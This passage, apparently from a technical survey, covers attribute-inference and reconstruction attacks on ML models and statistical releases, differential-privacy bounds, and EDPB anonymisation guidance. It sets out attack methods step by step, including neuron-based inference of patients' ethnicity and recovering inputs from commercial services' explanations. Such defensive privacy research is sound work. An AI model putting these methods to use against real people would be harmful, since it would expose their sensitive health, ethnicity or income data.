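Few real attackers know every other record. Suppose a hospital publishes how many of 100 patients have diabetes, with noise that gives ε = 1, and each patient is equally likely to have it or not. An attacker who knows the status of 99 patients can be right about the last one up to 73.1% of the time, but an attacker who knows nothing about those 99 would be right only 54% of the time even with the exact count, and adding noise can't raise that accuracy.

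Swanberg and colleagues' limits also apply to weaker attackers, but the calculation doesn't count these attackers' extra uncertainty as protection. If people's records are independent, however, the calculation can start from the attacker's own baseline.

The baseline can differ from person to person. Suppose an attacker wants the four-digit codes of 1,000 people from a release with ε = 1. If everyone chose their code at random, the attacker could expect to get at most 0.27 codes right. If a tenth of people use the same code, the attacker could get about 100 right without the release by guessing that code for everyone, and could expect to get at most 232 right with the release. Swanberg and colleagues also allow several guesses per person and count an attack as successful if any guess is close enough. The baseline is then the chance that a new record from the population would be close enough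 to at least one of the guesses.

Swanberg and colleagues follow Cummings and colleagues in describing an attacker by goal, prior knowledge, number of targets and measure of success. They note that reconstruction attacks have failed at values of ε from 100 to a billion. But those results offer little guidance to a data holder facing a different kind of attacker, and Cummings and colleagues argue that researchers haven't yet studied many of the relevant kinds.

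An attacker who knows less can still have a higher limit if their goal is easier. With ε = 1 and descriptions that fit one person in 5,000, an informed attacker can single out a particular person at most 0.05% of the time. An attacker who knows none of the records, but only wants to single out anyone in a dataset of 1,000, has a baseline of 16% and a limit of 54%. Kulynych and colleagues, who compare the two kinds of attacker, suspect that the proof behind the second limit is loose.

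The guarantee for DP-SGD covers an attacker who sees every noisy update, but developers usually publish only the final weights. Hayes and colleagues found that, at larger values of ε, the attack using every update had a far smaller error than the one using only the final model. The limits may therefore greatly overstate the risk from a published model, although a better attack on the final weights could narrow the difference.

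### Choosing a convenient baseline

The "baseline gaming" that Kulynych and colleagues warn against can hide a large risk. Suppose a hospital wants to publish statistics involving patients' countries of birth, and promises that no attacker will gain more than 20 percentage points. It assumes that attackers know nothing about the patients and sets the baseline at 1%. With Gaussian noise, the trade-off bound then requires Δ/σ to be at most 1.52.

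If real attackers can use names and addresses to guess the country correctly 20% of the time, the noise the hospital chose limits their success rate to 75%, a gain of 55 points. To keep its promise, the hospital needs a Δ/σ of at most 0.59, which requires about 2.6 times as much noise.

Kulynych and colleagues leave procedures for setting a realistic baseline to future work. Publishing the whole trade-off curve would let outsiders calculate the limit for any baseline they consider realistic.

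### People who appear in many records

Developers who train a language model on internet text usually can't tell which documents concern the same person. Kulynych and colleagues consider it more feasible to protect each document separately, but the limits then apply to each document rather than to each person.

They give a rule for converting between the two. If k records contain facts about one person, the analyst applies the function 1 − f to the baseline k times. With Gaussian noise, this is the same as multiplying Δ/σ by k. Suppose a developer protects each document with Δ/σ = 0.5, and the attacker wants to know a yes-or-no fact with a baseline of 50%. If the fact appears in one document, the two-value bound limits the attacker's success to 60%. The limit rises to 84% if the fact appears in four documents and to 99.4% if it appears in ten.

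The census counts each person once, but relatives' records can have much the same effect as counting someone several times. Suppose an attacker knows that a family of four share one of two equally likely ethnicities. Changing the family's ethnicity changes all four records, so Δ/σ for the state tables rises from 1.41 to about 5.7. This raises the limit on the attacker's success from 76% to 99.8%.

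## Experiments on what access to a model adds

The limits in the last two sections start from what an informed attacker could guess. Real attackers usually have far fewer records of other people, and they may be able to use a model trained on thousands of records to learn how the sensitive attribute relates to the others. To measure how much a model helps, Jayaraman and Evans gave attackers between 50 and 5,000 records and compared their success with and without one.

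The experiments used two datasets. One holds 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. The other holds 1,676,013 records from the US Census Bureau's 2019 survey data, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. Each model is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on 50,000 records. The hospital network was right for 61% of its training patients and 46% of other patients, so it overfitted noticeably. The census network scored 88% and 86%.

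### Black-box attacks compared with imputation

The first test measured ordinary accuracy, in percent.

| Method | Sex, census | Race, census | Sex, hospitals | Ethnicity, hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | 52 | 78 | 62 | 72 |
| Imputation | 59 | 82 | 66 | 72 |
| Yeom and colleagues' test of every copy | 57 | 65 | 57 | 58 |
| Mehnaz and colleagues' confidence attack | 63 | 6 | 59 | 60 |
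| Pick the value that gives the highest confidence in the true label | 63 | 6 | 62 | 64 |
| Multiply that confidence by the imputed probability | 64 | 83 | 68 | 74 |

Always guessing the most common value did at least as well as the three attacks in the middle of the table, except on sex in the census data. Two of those attacks don't account for how common each race is, and they guessed race correctly 6% of the time, worse than picking one of the seven categories at random.

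The attack in the last row beat imputation by 1 to 5 points. Jayaraman and Evans call the two similar and attribute the attack's success to the imputation it contains. But results varied by less than a point between runs, so the 5-point gain on sex in the census is unlikely to be chance. The gain may still have little to do with the model, because the attacks use the label and their formula for imputation doesn't. The label here is income, which is a clue to someone's sex even without a model, so an imputation that included it might close the gap.

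### Naming 100 patients

The second test measured precision. The attacker received 10,000 training records with the sensitive attribute missing and named the 100 people most likely to have a particular value. That value was Hispanic ethnicity in the hospital data, where 28% of patients have it, and Asian race in the census data, where 6% of people have it. The attacker's own sample came from the same population but contained none of the training records. The table gives the precision, in percent, averaged over five runs for each size of that sample.

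| Method | Hospitals, 5,000 | Hospitals, 500 | Hospitals, 50 | Census, 5,000 | Census, 500 | Census, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Model's confidence | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neurons | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| Neurons multiplied by imputation | 59 | 62 | 42 | 88 | 80 | 71 |

An attacker with 5,000 records does better using imputation alone, without the model. With 500 or 50 records, the attack on the model's neurons finds more people than imputation does, and its precision on the hospital data stays near 50% at every sample size. Using the model's confidence scores works no better than naming people at random.

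The neuron attack needs so little data because the network has already learned from 50,000 records how ethnicity correlates with diagnosis, type of admission, charges and other attributes. The attacker gets this missing knowledge of the population from the model, and uses the small sample only to find the ten neurons that best indicate ethnicity. The attacker enters "Hispanic" for every candidate when running their records through the network, so any difference between their scores comes from the rest of their records.

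The baselines for small samples are probably too low, though. With 50 hospital records, imputation was right for 24% of the people it named, while naming patients at random would have been right for 28%. In the census data, imputation did worse with 500 records than with 50. An attacker with 500 records could therefore discard 450 and expect a precision of 55%, which would cut the neuron attack's gain from 57 points to 27. Jayaraman and Evans imputed with a neural network, and a simpler method might have made better use of a few hundred records.

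An attacker may also have many records, but from unrepresentative hospitals. With 5,000 records from the 266 smallest hospitals, where only about a fifth of patients are Hispanic, imputation reached 44%, the neuron attack reached 49%, and multiplying the two together gave 52%. With 5,000 records from the seven largest hospitals, imputation reached 63%, about the same as with a random sample.

### Patients whom imputation misses

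Even an attacker with 5,000 hospital records can learn something about a few people from the neurons. Jayaraman and Evans looked for patients to whom imputation gave less than a 30% chance of being Hispanic but whom the neuron attack scored above 0.9 out of 1. They found about 76 among the 10,000, and about 39 of them were Hispanic. If the imputed probabilities had been accurate, at most 23 would have been.

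For these 76 people, the model raised the attacker's precision from below 30% to 51%, although an attacker who named them all would be wrong about 37 of them. The group is less than 1% of the candidates, so it hardly affects any average. In the census data, the group was only about four people, three of them Asian.

Some of these patients may stand out only because the attacker's sample contained few people like them. When Jayaraman and Evans trained the imputation on 50,000 records, the highest probability it assigned rose from 0.6 to 1, so a better-informed attacker might have identified some of the 39 without the model.

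### Removing records and adding noise

A hospital could run the attack itself, remove the exposed patients from the training data and train the model again. Jayaraman and Evans tried this with the 39 patients. After retraining, 23 of them were still exposed, and 11 other patients were newly exposed. Removing the 39 may not be why 16 of them were no longer exposed, because a retrained network also differs by chance.

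They then trained the models with differential privacy at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The census model's accuracy stayed at 86%, while the hospital model's fell from 46% to 30%. The table shows the neuron attack's precision, in percent, under both defences.

| Data and size of the attacker's sample | No defence | Exposed records removed | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 5,000 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
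| Hospitals, 500 | 52 | 54 | 48 |
| Hospitals, 50 | 47 | 46 | 46 |
| Census, 5,000 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| Census, 500 | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Census, 50 | 67 | 73 | 76 |

Most of the differences are within the variation between runs. Neither defence removes the link between ethnicity and the other attributes, which the attack uses. Taking 39 people out of 50,000 leaves the link almost unchanged. Differential privacy hides the effect of one record at a time, but the link shows up in thousands of records. In the census model, noise may even have made the attack slightly easier, because the average correlation between the ten chosen neurons and Asian race rose from 0.29 to 0.38.

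In the warfarin study, the noise at ε = 1 spoiled the pattern the model was meant to learn, but the model was trained on only 2,644 patients. A model trained on 50,000 records can still learn a pattern at the same ε.

These results are consistent with the proofs, which limit an attacker's gain over the baseline of someone who knows every other training record. Imputation from 5,000 records reached 62% for the hospitals and 91% for the census, so a person who knows the other 49,999 should do at least as well. On the differentially private models, no version of the neuron attack exceeded those two figures, even when combined with imputation, so its gain over that person's baseline was zero or less.

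The gap between members and non-members was also tiny. With a sample of 5,000, the neuron attack on the private hospital model had a precision of 49% for training patients and 48% for others. For the census, the figures were 88% and 89%. As Jayaraman points out in *Attribute Inference Attacks Pose Distribution Inference Risk to Models*, differential privacy limits this gap, but not how much the model helps an attacker who knew little about the population.

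### Telling a record from a near copy

Other researchers had concluded that attribute inference should fail wherever membership inference does. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found in *On the (In)Feasibility of Attribute Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* that attribute inference can fail even where membership inference works.

A membership test usually has to tell a training record from a random person's record, which differs in many ways. Using the test to infer an attribute is harder. Suppose a hospital trained its model on the record of a 52-year-old woman with diabetes. The model may fit her record noticeably better than a stranger's. But to infer her diabetes, the test must accept her true record and reject a copy that differs only in the diabetes box, and the model may fit that copy nearly as well.

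Zhao and colleagues turned this into a game called strong membership inference. A referee picks a training record and tosses a coin. On heads the attacker gets that record, and on tails a plausible record within a distance r of it. For yes-or-no data, the distance is the number of answers that differ. They proved that an attack can succeed at ordinary membership inference but fail at this game, and that attribute inference is impossible without succeeding at it. The second result holds for any attribute attack, including those that don't use a membership test.

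The experiments tested five membership attacks on four kinds of classifier, using eight datasets derived from three public ones. The attacks could detect members but couldn't tell them from similar records that weren't members. Three attribute attacks built on them had almost no advantage, even on models that overfitted heavily. However, attackers could achieve the easier goal of finding values close to the true ones, and they did so better the more the model overfitted.

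This seems to conflict with the success of the neuron attack because the two papers measure different things. Jayaraman and Evans trace the earlier conclusion to Yeom and colleagues' definition of advantage as the member gap, which leaves out population patterns.

### Targeting the groups most at risk

In *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*, Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) asked whether an attacker who doesn't know anyone's sensitive attribute could find the people about whom a model reveals most. In their main example, the attacker uses a model that predicts income to infer marital status. Changing "single" to "married" in the model's input will strongly affect its confidence in a state where married people are much more likely to have high incomes, but will make little difference in a state where marital status and income are unrelated.

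The attacker measures this as follows.

1. Enter each person's record twice, once as married and once as single, and keep the people for whom the model predicts the true label both times.
2. Plot each of them as a point, with one confidence score on each axis.
3. Within each group, such as a state, fit one line through the points for high earners and another through those for low earners.
4. Rank the groups by the angle between the two lines. A wide angle means that marital status matters a lot to the model.

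To test the ranking, Kabir and colleagues sampled the 2019 census data so that the correlation between marital status and income ranged from 0 in one state to −0.5 in another. The attacker's ranking of the states closely matched their ranking by the actual accuracy of two attacks, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.91. For groups of hospital patients, the correlations were about −0.92, so the order was almost exactly reversed. Kabir and colleagues count this as a success too because the ranking is still informative, but an attacker who didn't know it was reversed would have picked the groups least vulnerable to the attacks.

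They then attacked only the top-ranked groups. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of Mehnaz and colleagues' label-only attack and of imputation by two attackers, one whose sample matches the training data and one whose sample doesn't. The older census data is the set Mehnaz and colleagues used, with its natural correlations.

| Data and targets | Attack on the model | Imputation, matching sample | Imputation, different sample |
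|---|---|---|---|
| Older census data, everyone | 70.6 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| Older census data, a tenth chosen by occupation | 81.7 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Older census data, a tenth chosen by four attributes | 86.8 | 77.9 | 68.7 |
| Hospital data, everyone | 61.5 | 59.3 | 51.6 |
| Hospital data, 1% chosen by five attributes | 100 | 78.4 | 43.2 |

The attacker is right 71% of the time on average, but 82% or 87% of the time for a tenth of the population. Much of that improvement doesn't depend on the model, since an attacker with a good sample can do equally well without it by concentrating on predictable occupations.

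The gains in the third and last rows are harder to interpret. Each attacker chose their own targets, so the 86.8% and the 77.9% describe different people. Most people in a group defined by several attributes may also share the same marital status or sex, in which case a guess would be accurate without any attack. Running imputation on the group that the model attack selected would settle this. The hospital result also depends on correlations that the researchers set when they drew the sample.

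Kabir and colleagues argue that the fair baseline is imputation from a sample that doesn't match, because outsiders can rarely get one that does. When they skewed the mix of married and single people in the attacker's sample far enough, imputation did worse than both attacks on the model, however large the sample was. But published statistics give the share of adults who are married, so an attacker could correct much of that skew by giving the under-represented group more weight. The argument is stronger for differences within small groups, which are harder to correct.

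As a defence, the researchers dropped training records until every group had the same correlation as the group where it was weakest. For the most exposed state, this cut one attack's accuracy from 73.8% to 62.9%.

### A person's neighbours in the data

An overlapping team carried the idea from groups to individuals in 2026. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues, in *Can we estimate privacy vulnerability of individual records?*, look at the training records most like the target's. A neighbour has the same label and differs by less than 5 in total, where each mismatched category counts as 1 and each numerical difference is measured in standard deviations. They call a record vulnerable if

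share of neighbours with the target's sensitive value > share of all records with that value.

This rule doesn't use the model, but it predicted well whether an attack on the model would be right. For the label-only attack, its predictions were correct for 98.5% of records in the 2019 census data, 97.9% in the older census data and 99.3% in the hospital data. They were correct less often for the confidence attack on a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), at 77.6%, and for the best of the black-box attacks in Jayaraman and Evans's comparison, at 72.9%.

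The accuracy is less surprising when the attribute is split evenly. A record then counts as vulnerable exactly when more than half of its neighbours share its value. Someone who copied the neighbours' majority value would guess correctly for exactly those records. So the label-only attack on the census model gave almost the same answers as imputation by someone who had the training data.

An experiment by Kabir and colleagues supports this reading. They picked 100 people from the 2019 census data and changed each person's neighbourhood until half the neighbours were married and half single. They then trained a separate model on each of the 100 altered datasets. With the neighbours evenly split, the two attacks inferred marital status correctly for 51 and 49 of the 100 people, no better than a coin toss. They found no trace of the person's own marital status in the model, though a test on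 only 100 people could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

Their defence aims to make neighbourhoods less informative. It works in four steps.

1. For each value of the sensitive attribute, repeat records from the smaller of the vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups until the two are the same size.
2. Spread the records over five subsets, train a network on each, and average the five networks' weights.
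3. Do this for five different random splits, which gives five averaged models.
4. Answer each query by a majority vote of the five.

The next table gives the results in percent, again for the label-only attack. The last column comes from models trained without the sensitive attribute.

| Data | Imputation | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence | Model accuracy, no defence | Model accuracy, with defence | Model accuracy, attribute left out |
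|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 census | 65.8 | 69.8 | 35.1 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| Older census | 66.3 | 70.6 | 65.8 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 82.0 |
| Hospitals | 69.0 | 70.4 | 55.3 | 80.5 | 76.1 | 76.6 |

Even without a defence, the attack beat imputation by only 1.4 to 4.3 percentage points. The defence brought it below imputation on all three datasets. The attack's 35.1% accuracy on the 2019 census overstates the protection, because an attacker who noticed that the answers were usually wrong could swap them all and be right 64.9% of the time, though that is still slightly below imputation.

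The defence reduced accuracy by 3 to 5 points. Leaving the sensitive attribute out of the training data reduced it less in every case, and it makes this kind of attack impossible, since the model no longer has an input where the attacker can try both values of the attribute. Kabir and colleagues reply that a data holder can't always leave the attribute out. Some medical models, for example, are useless without a patient's diagnosis. By their own results, though, leaving it out is the better choice where possible.

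The same paper retested the best black-box attack from Jayaraman and Evans's comparison, which multiplies the model's confidence by the imputed probability. The attack inferred marital status with 64.4% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for imputation, in line with the original finding. The 2025 study also reran the neuron attack and found that it did poorly when the correlation in the training data was much stronger than in the attacker's sample. These retests used small networks on the same kind of table. The network in the 2026 paper has 56 neurons in its hidden layers, so the results are weak evidence of how much access to a large current model would add.

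### What explanations reveal

Leaving a sensitive attribute out of the data may not protect it if a service explains its predictions. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) showed that explanations can reveal race or sex even when the attribute is in neither the training data nor the query, because other inputs act as proxies for it. According to *SoK*, a 2026 review of explanation attacks, giving the attacker the prediction as well as the explanation didn't reliably improve the guesses and sometimes made them worse.

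Explanations can reveal even more when the attribute is among the inputs. A common type uses Shapley values, which divide the difference between a person's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. In a linear model with independent inputs, each input's share is its weight times its difference from its average. Suppose a hospital's forecast adds three nights for diabetes, which 15% of patients have. The share for diabetes is then 3 × 0.85 = +2.55 nights for a patient who has it and 3 × (−0.15) = −0.45 nights for one who doesn't, so anyone who obtains the explanation can tell whether the patient has diabetes.

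*SoK* describes two studies of such attacks. Toma and Kikuchi showed that an attacker can recover all the inputs to a linear regression without error from its exact Shapley values. Luo and colleagues attacked explanations from Google, Microsoft and IBM services. Their attacker first sent in made-up records to learn how inputs relate to explanations, then reconstructed another customer's inputs from that customer's explanation report. The attacker has to obtain the report, for example from a leak or because the customer shared it.

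The right baseline for all of these attacks is what the same attacker could infer without the explanation. Duddu and Boutet's comparison with predictions alone doesn't show how much explanations add for someone who already knows the target's other attributes. *SoK* therefore recommends also comparing such attacks with guesses based on how common each value is and on the proxies.

Differential privacy in training doesn't prevent these attacks, because the person at risk is the one who sent the query, who may never have been in the training data.

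### Protecting the person who asks

*Robust Privacy* proposes a guarantee for people who query a model. A predicted label can't reveal which of several similar inputs someone entered if all of them get that label. An input x has (R, α)-robust privacy if, with probability at least 1 − α, every input within distance R of x gets the same label as x.

Suppose an attacker sees one label and must decide whether it came from x or from some other input within distance R, with even odds beforehand. With probability at least 1 − α the two labels are the same, and the attacker can only toss a coin. Even if the attacker is always right the rest of the time,

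success ≤ (1 − α)/2 + α = 1/2 + α/2.

At α = 0.01, the attacker is right at most 50.5% of the time.

To get this guarantee, the service runs the model on thousands of copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and returns the most frequent label. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the top label comes up with probability at least p and every other label with probability at most q, then

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)].

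For σ = 1, p = 90% and q = 10%, R is 1.28. If the service measures all inputs in standard deviations, and the standard deviation of age is 15 years, changing only a person's age by up to 19 years wouldn't change the label.

*Robust Privacy* tests the method on 100,000 health insurance records, with a model that labels people as high risk or not. The attacker knows everything about a person except age and sees the label "high risk". The attacker queries the model with different ages to find the youngest that still gets this label. The range of possible ages then runs from that one to 60, the highest age the search covers. The table shows results with 5,000 noisy copies per query. The last column is calculated for someone with the median range, assuming all ages in it are equally likely.

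| Noise σ | Median range of possible ages (years) | Model accuracy | Chance of guessing the age within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 100% | 43% |
| 0.1 | 23.4 | 99.9% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 27.7 | 92.9% | 36% |
| 1.0 | 30.0 | 84.2% | 33% |

The strongest noise widens the range by about six and a half years and lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. That is a large loss, since labelling everybody "not high risk" would already be right 63% of the time. Using 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 improved both privacy and accuracy, but each query takes five times as much computing. The unprotected model was perfectly accurate, which is unusual, so the trade-off may differ for models that make mistakes.

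The guarantee is weakest where an attribute matters most to the prediction. If diabetes alone determines whether a service recommends insulin, the inputs with and without diabetes must get different labels for the service to be useful, so R can't be large enough to cover both.

It also applies only to the label. A service that returns an explanation as well would have to protect the explanation separately. *SoK* gives an example from membership inference, where a defence called MemGuard disguised a model's confidence scores but left its explanations unchanged. Attacks that used the explanations still reached an AUC of about 0.87 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance.

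## Whether inference from population patterns is a privacy loss

The neuron attack on the hospital model relied on a pattern that holds for patients in general, not on any one patient's record. Researchers disagree about whether such a guess is a loss of privacy, so they measure attacks differently.

### The argument that it isn't

In 2021 a team led by Kenny used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. The predictions seemed as accurate with differentially private data as with the 2010 data. The team concluded that the differentially private method might not protect everyone's privacy. Mark Bun, Damien Desfontaines, Cynthia Dwork and seven other researchers replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021).

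1. Research is useful because its findings also hold for people who took no part. Studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows that a 40-year-old man smokes can infer that he has a raised risk, even if the studies ended before he was born.
2. A release can't expose the record of someone who isn't in the data.
3. The inference about the smoker therefore doesn't violate his privacy. If it did, science itself would be a privacy attack.
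4. Someone who did take part is in the same position if the inference would have worked as well without their record. Their privacy loss is only what taking part adds.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second fails when people's records depend on each other, as relatives' records do. The third assumes that a release can harm someone's privacy only by exposing a record, which critics reject.

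Bun and colleagues also argue that a prediction from name and address isn't about the individual, because it changes if she moves across the country. The change shows that the prediction comes from a general pattern, but the prediction can still harm her. A landlord could predict her ethnicity from her present name and address and turn her away because of it.

### Why no release can satisfy a stricter rule

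In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody with access to a statistical database should be able to learn anything about a person that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can satisfy this rule against every attacker.

They illustrate the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose her exact height is a secret, and an attacker knows only that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. If someone publishes the average heights of women by nationality, the attacker can work out her height, whether or not she is in the data.

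The proof constructs a similar hint for any useful release. Suppose someone who has seen the hospital's data tells an attacker, "Your colleague has diabetes if and only if the average stay last year was above four nights." If the attacker thinks an average above four nights is as likely as one below, the hint alone leaves the chance that she has diabetes at 15%. Once the hospital publishes the average, the attacker knows whether she has diabetes. Adding noise to the average doesn't help unless the noise is large enough to move it across four nights.

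For a secret of ℓ bits, the construction works as follows.

1. Take the answers that people will be able to learn from the release, and compute from them a string r of ℓ bits that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the answers.
2. Combine r with the secret by flipping each bit of the secret where r has a 1. Give the result to the attacker, along with the recipe for computing r.
3. Without the release, the attacker can't compute r, and the combined string looks random.
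4. With the release, the attacker computes r and flips the same bits back.

This requires answers that are hard to predict. Dwork and Naor measure unpredictability by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest set of answers. It is the baseline for guessing the answers, written in bits, so a baseline of 1/8 is 3 bits. The proof needs at least three bits for every bit of the secret, plus a margin. The attacker's success with the release then exceeds the success of anyone who has only the hint by at least

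1 − (γ + μ + ν + 2^−ℓ).

Here γ is the largest chance that the data contains no secret of that length, μ limits the success of an attacker who has the release but no hint, and ν measures how far r is from truly random. All four terms can be small, so the difference can be close to 100 percentage points. For noisy releases, Dwork and Naor use error-correcting codes so that the attacker still gets the same r.

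They concede that this attacker is "arguably contrived". Anyone who could compose the hint about the colleague could reveal her diagnosis directly. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds against every attacker, but it doesn't show that ordinary attackers learn much from ordinary releases.

Differential privacy avoids the problem by offering a weaker guarantee. If an insurer consults a differentially private database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross, including her record will hardly affect the decision, although the data as a whole may. The limits on an attacker's gain also hold despite the theorem. An informed attacker who heard the hint about diabetes would usually know from the other patients' records whether the average was above four nights, so the attacker's baseline would already be close to 100%.

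### When nobody knew the pattern before

*Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (Cormode, 2010) replaced the contrived hint with the ordinary assumption that a person's secret relates to their age, sex and other visible attributes much as it does for everyone else. The attacker then learns that relationship from differentially private counts.

1. Ask how many people have each combination of a sensitive value and one known attribute, such as "married" and "works in sales". The data holder adds noise to every count.
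2. Use the counts to estimate how common each known attribute is among people with each sensitive value.
3. For a target, multiply the rates for all their known attributes by the overall frequency of the sensitive value, and name the value with the largest product.

At values of ε between 0.1 and 1, the noise changes each count by a single- or double-digit number, which is too little to much affect rates based on thousands of people. In a census-like survey of 30,718 adults, the attack assigned a probability above 80% to one marital status for more than 8,000 of them. In some of Cormode's tests, up to 85% of such confident guesses were correct. The attack was about as accurate for people he had kept out of the data, so the member gap was close to zero.

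Cormode accepts that inferring someone's secret from population patterns does not violate differential privacy. But an attacker who is now confident of the secret doesn't care whether that person's data was included. In his example, an attacker who would never have paid for a genetic study costing millions of dollars can build a classifier for free from its published statistics.

Jayaraman and Evans argue that an inference from a population pattern is harmless science only if the attacker already knew the pattern, so they compare the attacker's success with and without the model.

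*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that comparing what people knew before and after a release treats everything they learn from it as a privacy violation, including the fact that smoking causes cancer. A rule against any such gain in knowledge would forbid almost all useful statistics.

Cormode concedes much of this, since finding the pattern may be the reason for collecting the data. He suggests that the harm depends on how people use it. A person who reads that a habit lowers the risk of heart disease can take it up, while a healthcare provider could use the same finding to decide whom to treat first. The certainty needed also varies, since a blackmailer may not mind a few false accusations, while a police force might need strong evidence to get a warrant. A wrong guess can do as much damage as a right one if, say, an insurer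 refuses cover because of it.

Rules on use therefore look more suitable than a ban on publishing. A law can stop insurers from setting prices by predicted illness while leaving the research available to doctors. Such a law does little to stop blackmailers, who are already breaking the law.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Bun and colleagues deny that inference from a population pattern is a *violation*, while Cormode makes the weaker claim that it is a *disclosure*. A data holder can count a newly revealed pattern as a loss to the people it describes and still decide that publishing it is right.

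### A disease model, a family and a small minority

Suppose researchers publish a disease model trained on a million patients. It shows that 80% of people with a certain pattern of blood results develop a condition that affects 10% of the population. Without the model, an insurer would have guessed that applicants with the pattern wouldn't develop the condition, and would have been correct for 20% of them. Using the model, the insurer guesses that they will, which is correct for 80%.

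The member gap is the right measure of privacy loss if we count only the loss that comes from taking part, and here it is practically zero. If we count everything the attacker gains from the release, we should measure the improvement over what the attacker knew before, which is 60 percentage points. The member gap would be the same if every insurer had known the pattern for years, so it can't help the researchers judge what publication will change. The improvement depends on the attacker, and may be zero for an insurer with good records of its own.

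Relatives are harder to fit into either view. Suppose a father takes part in a study of a genetic disease that each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting. One man in 100 is a carrier. If the release reveals that he is a carrier, the chance that his daughter has inherited the disease rises from about 0.5% to 50%. She never took part, so she has no record to remove, but removing her father's would prevent the inference. Francis and Wagner therefore limit the principle in step 2 to people who are independent of everyone in the data.

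In *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014) describe learning that a family is highly susceptible to a genetic condition as a breach of "population privacy", and learning that a particular patient has it as a breach of "individual privacy". They use "privacy" to mean only individual privacy because people can't easily protect themselves against breaches of population privacy. That is a practical reason for setting it aside, but it doesn't show that members of the family lose nothing when others learn of their susceptibility.

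Differential privacy gives her some protection anyway. At ε = 1, an attacker who knows all the other records can raise the probability that her father is a carrier from 1% to at most 2.7%, so her own probability rises to at most about 1.3%. As with the identical twins, the protection weakens as more relatives take part, and for ten relatives the factor of 2.7 becomes about 22,000. Dwork and Naor expect this weakening because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups, but no particular number of relatives separates a family from a large group.

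Statistics about a small minority fall between these two cases. Suppose a town surveys all 20 members of an ethnic minority and reports that 18 have a condition that affects 10% of residents overall. An outsider who knew only the overall rate would guess that none of the 20 has the condition, and would be right about two of them. After reading the report, the outsider would guess that all 20 have it and be right about 18, a gain in accuracy of 80 percentage points.

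If one person had refused to take part, the report would still have shown at least 17 cases among the other 19, and the outsider would have made the same guess about that person. The member gap is therefore zero for each of the 20, even though their combined records are the only source of the pattern. Noise with ε = 1 typically changes the count by about one, which wouldn't change the guess either. The census attack on people outside their block's majority, by contrast, depended on the records of single residents.

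### How European guidance treats inference

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data. A 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, made inference one of its three criteria for anonymity, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*. Francis and Wagner say the opinion didn't explain how to recognise excessive inference.

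The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), adopted a draft replacement on 7 July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define when an inference counts against a release. It must be "specific", meaning that it concerns one identified or identifiable person. It must also be "meaningful", which requires that

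- using the inferred information could affect the person's rights and interests,
- the inference relies on the released data, and
- nobody could have drawn it from general knowledge or from data about the population at large.

The data holder should ideally trace how someone would draw the inference. If that isn't possible, the EDPB suggests comparing the release with one made without the person's records. If the inference works equally well from both, it doesn't come from that person's data. When neither method is possible, the data holder can try to show that general knowledge would have been enough to draw the inference.

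| Published data | Inference | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The statement "Green is a popular colour" | Connor likes green | Not meaningful, because it follows from information about the population |
| A bank's anonymised loan records | A new applicant is likely to default | Not meaningful; the applicant was never in the data |
| Total pay of six engineers, €550,000, and of five of them, €480,000 | The sixth earns €70,000 | Breaks the criterion for anyone who can see both figures |
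| A staff survey in which a whole team gave scores of 3 or less out of 5 | Every member is critical of the company culture | Relates to each member individually |
| Staff data that lets an attacker infer one salary correctly, without knowing whose guess is right | That employee's salary | Doesn't break the criterion, because the attacker can't be confident |

The EDPB thus largely agrees with Bun and colleagues on what may be published. The default pattern counts as information about the population even if the bank learned it from the release. But the guidelines also treat the inferred statement as personal data. For example, "Connor likes green" falls under the GDPR even though the remark about green doesn't. An insurer in the EU that applies the disease model to a named applicant is likewise handling personal data, so European law regulates the use of the pattern rather than its publication.

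The town's survey could pass one of the draft's tests and fail another. The inference about each of the 20 residents doesn't rely on that resident's data, judging by the comparison with and without their record. But the EDPB defines the "population at large" as a large group about whom researchers extrapolate from a sample, which doesn't describe 20 people whom the town surveyed individually. The EDPB also warns about inferences where several records match a person and nearly all have the same value.

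The EDPB's guidelines are stricter than Francis and Wagner about attacks that succeed on very few people. Francis and Wagner's measure allows serious exposure of one person in 1,000. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and one successful identification can be enough to show that an attack works. It applies the same criterion to AI models and synthetic data, where an attacker can enter what they know about someone and look for new information in the output.

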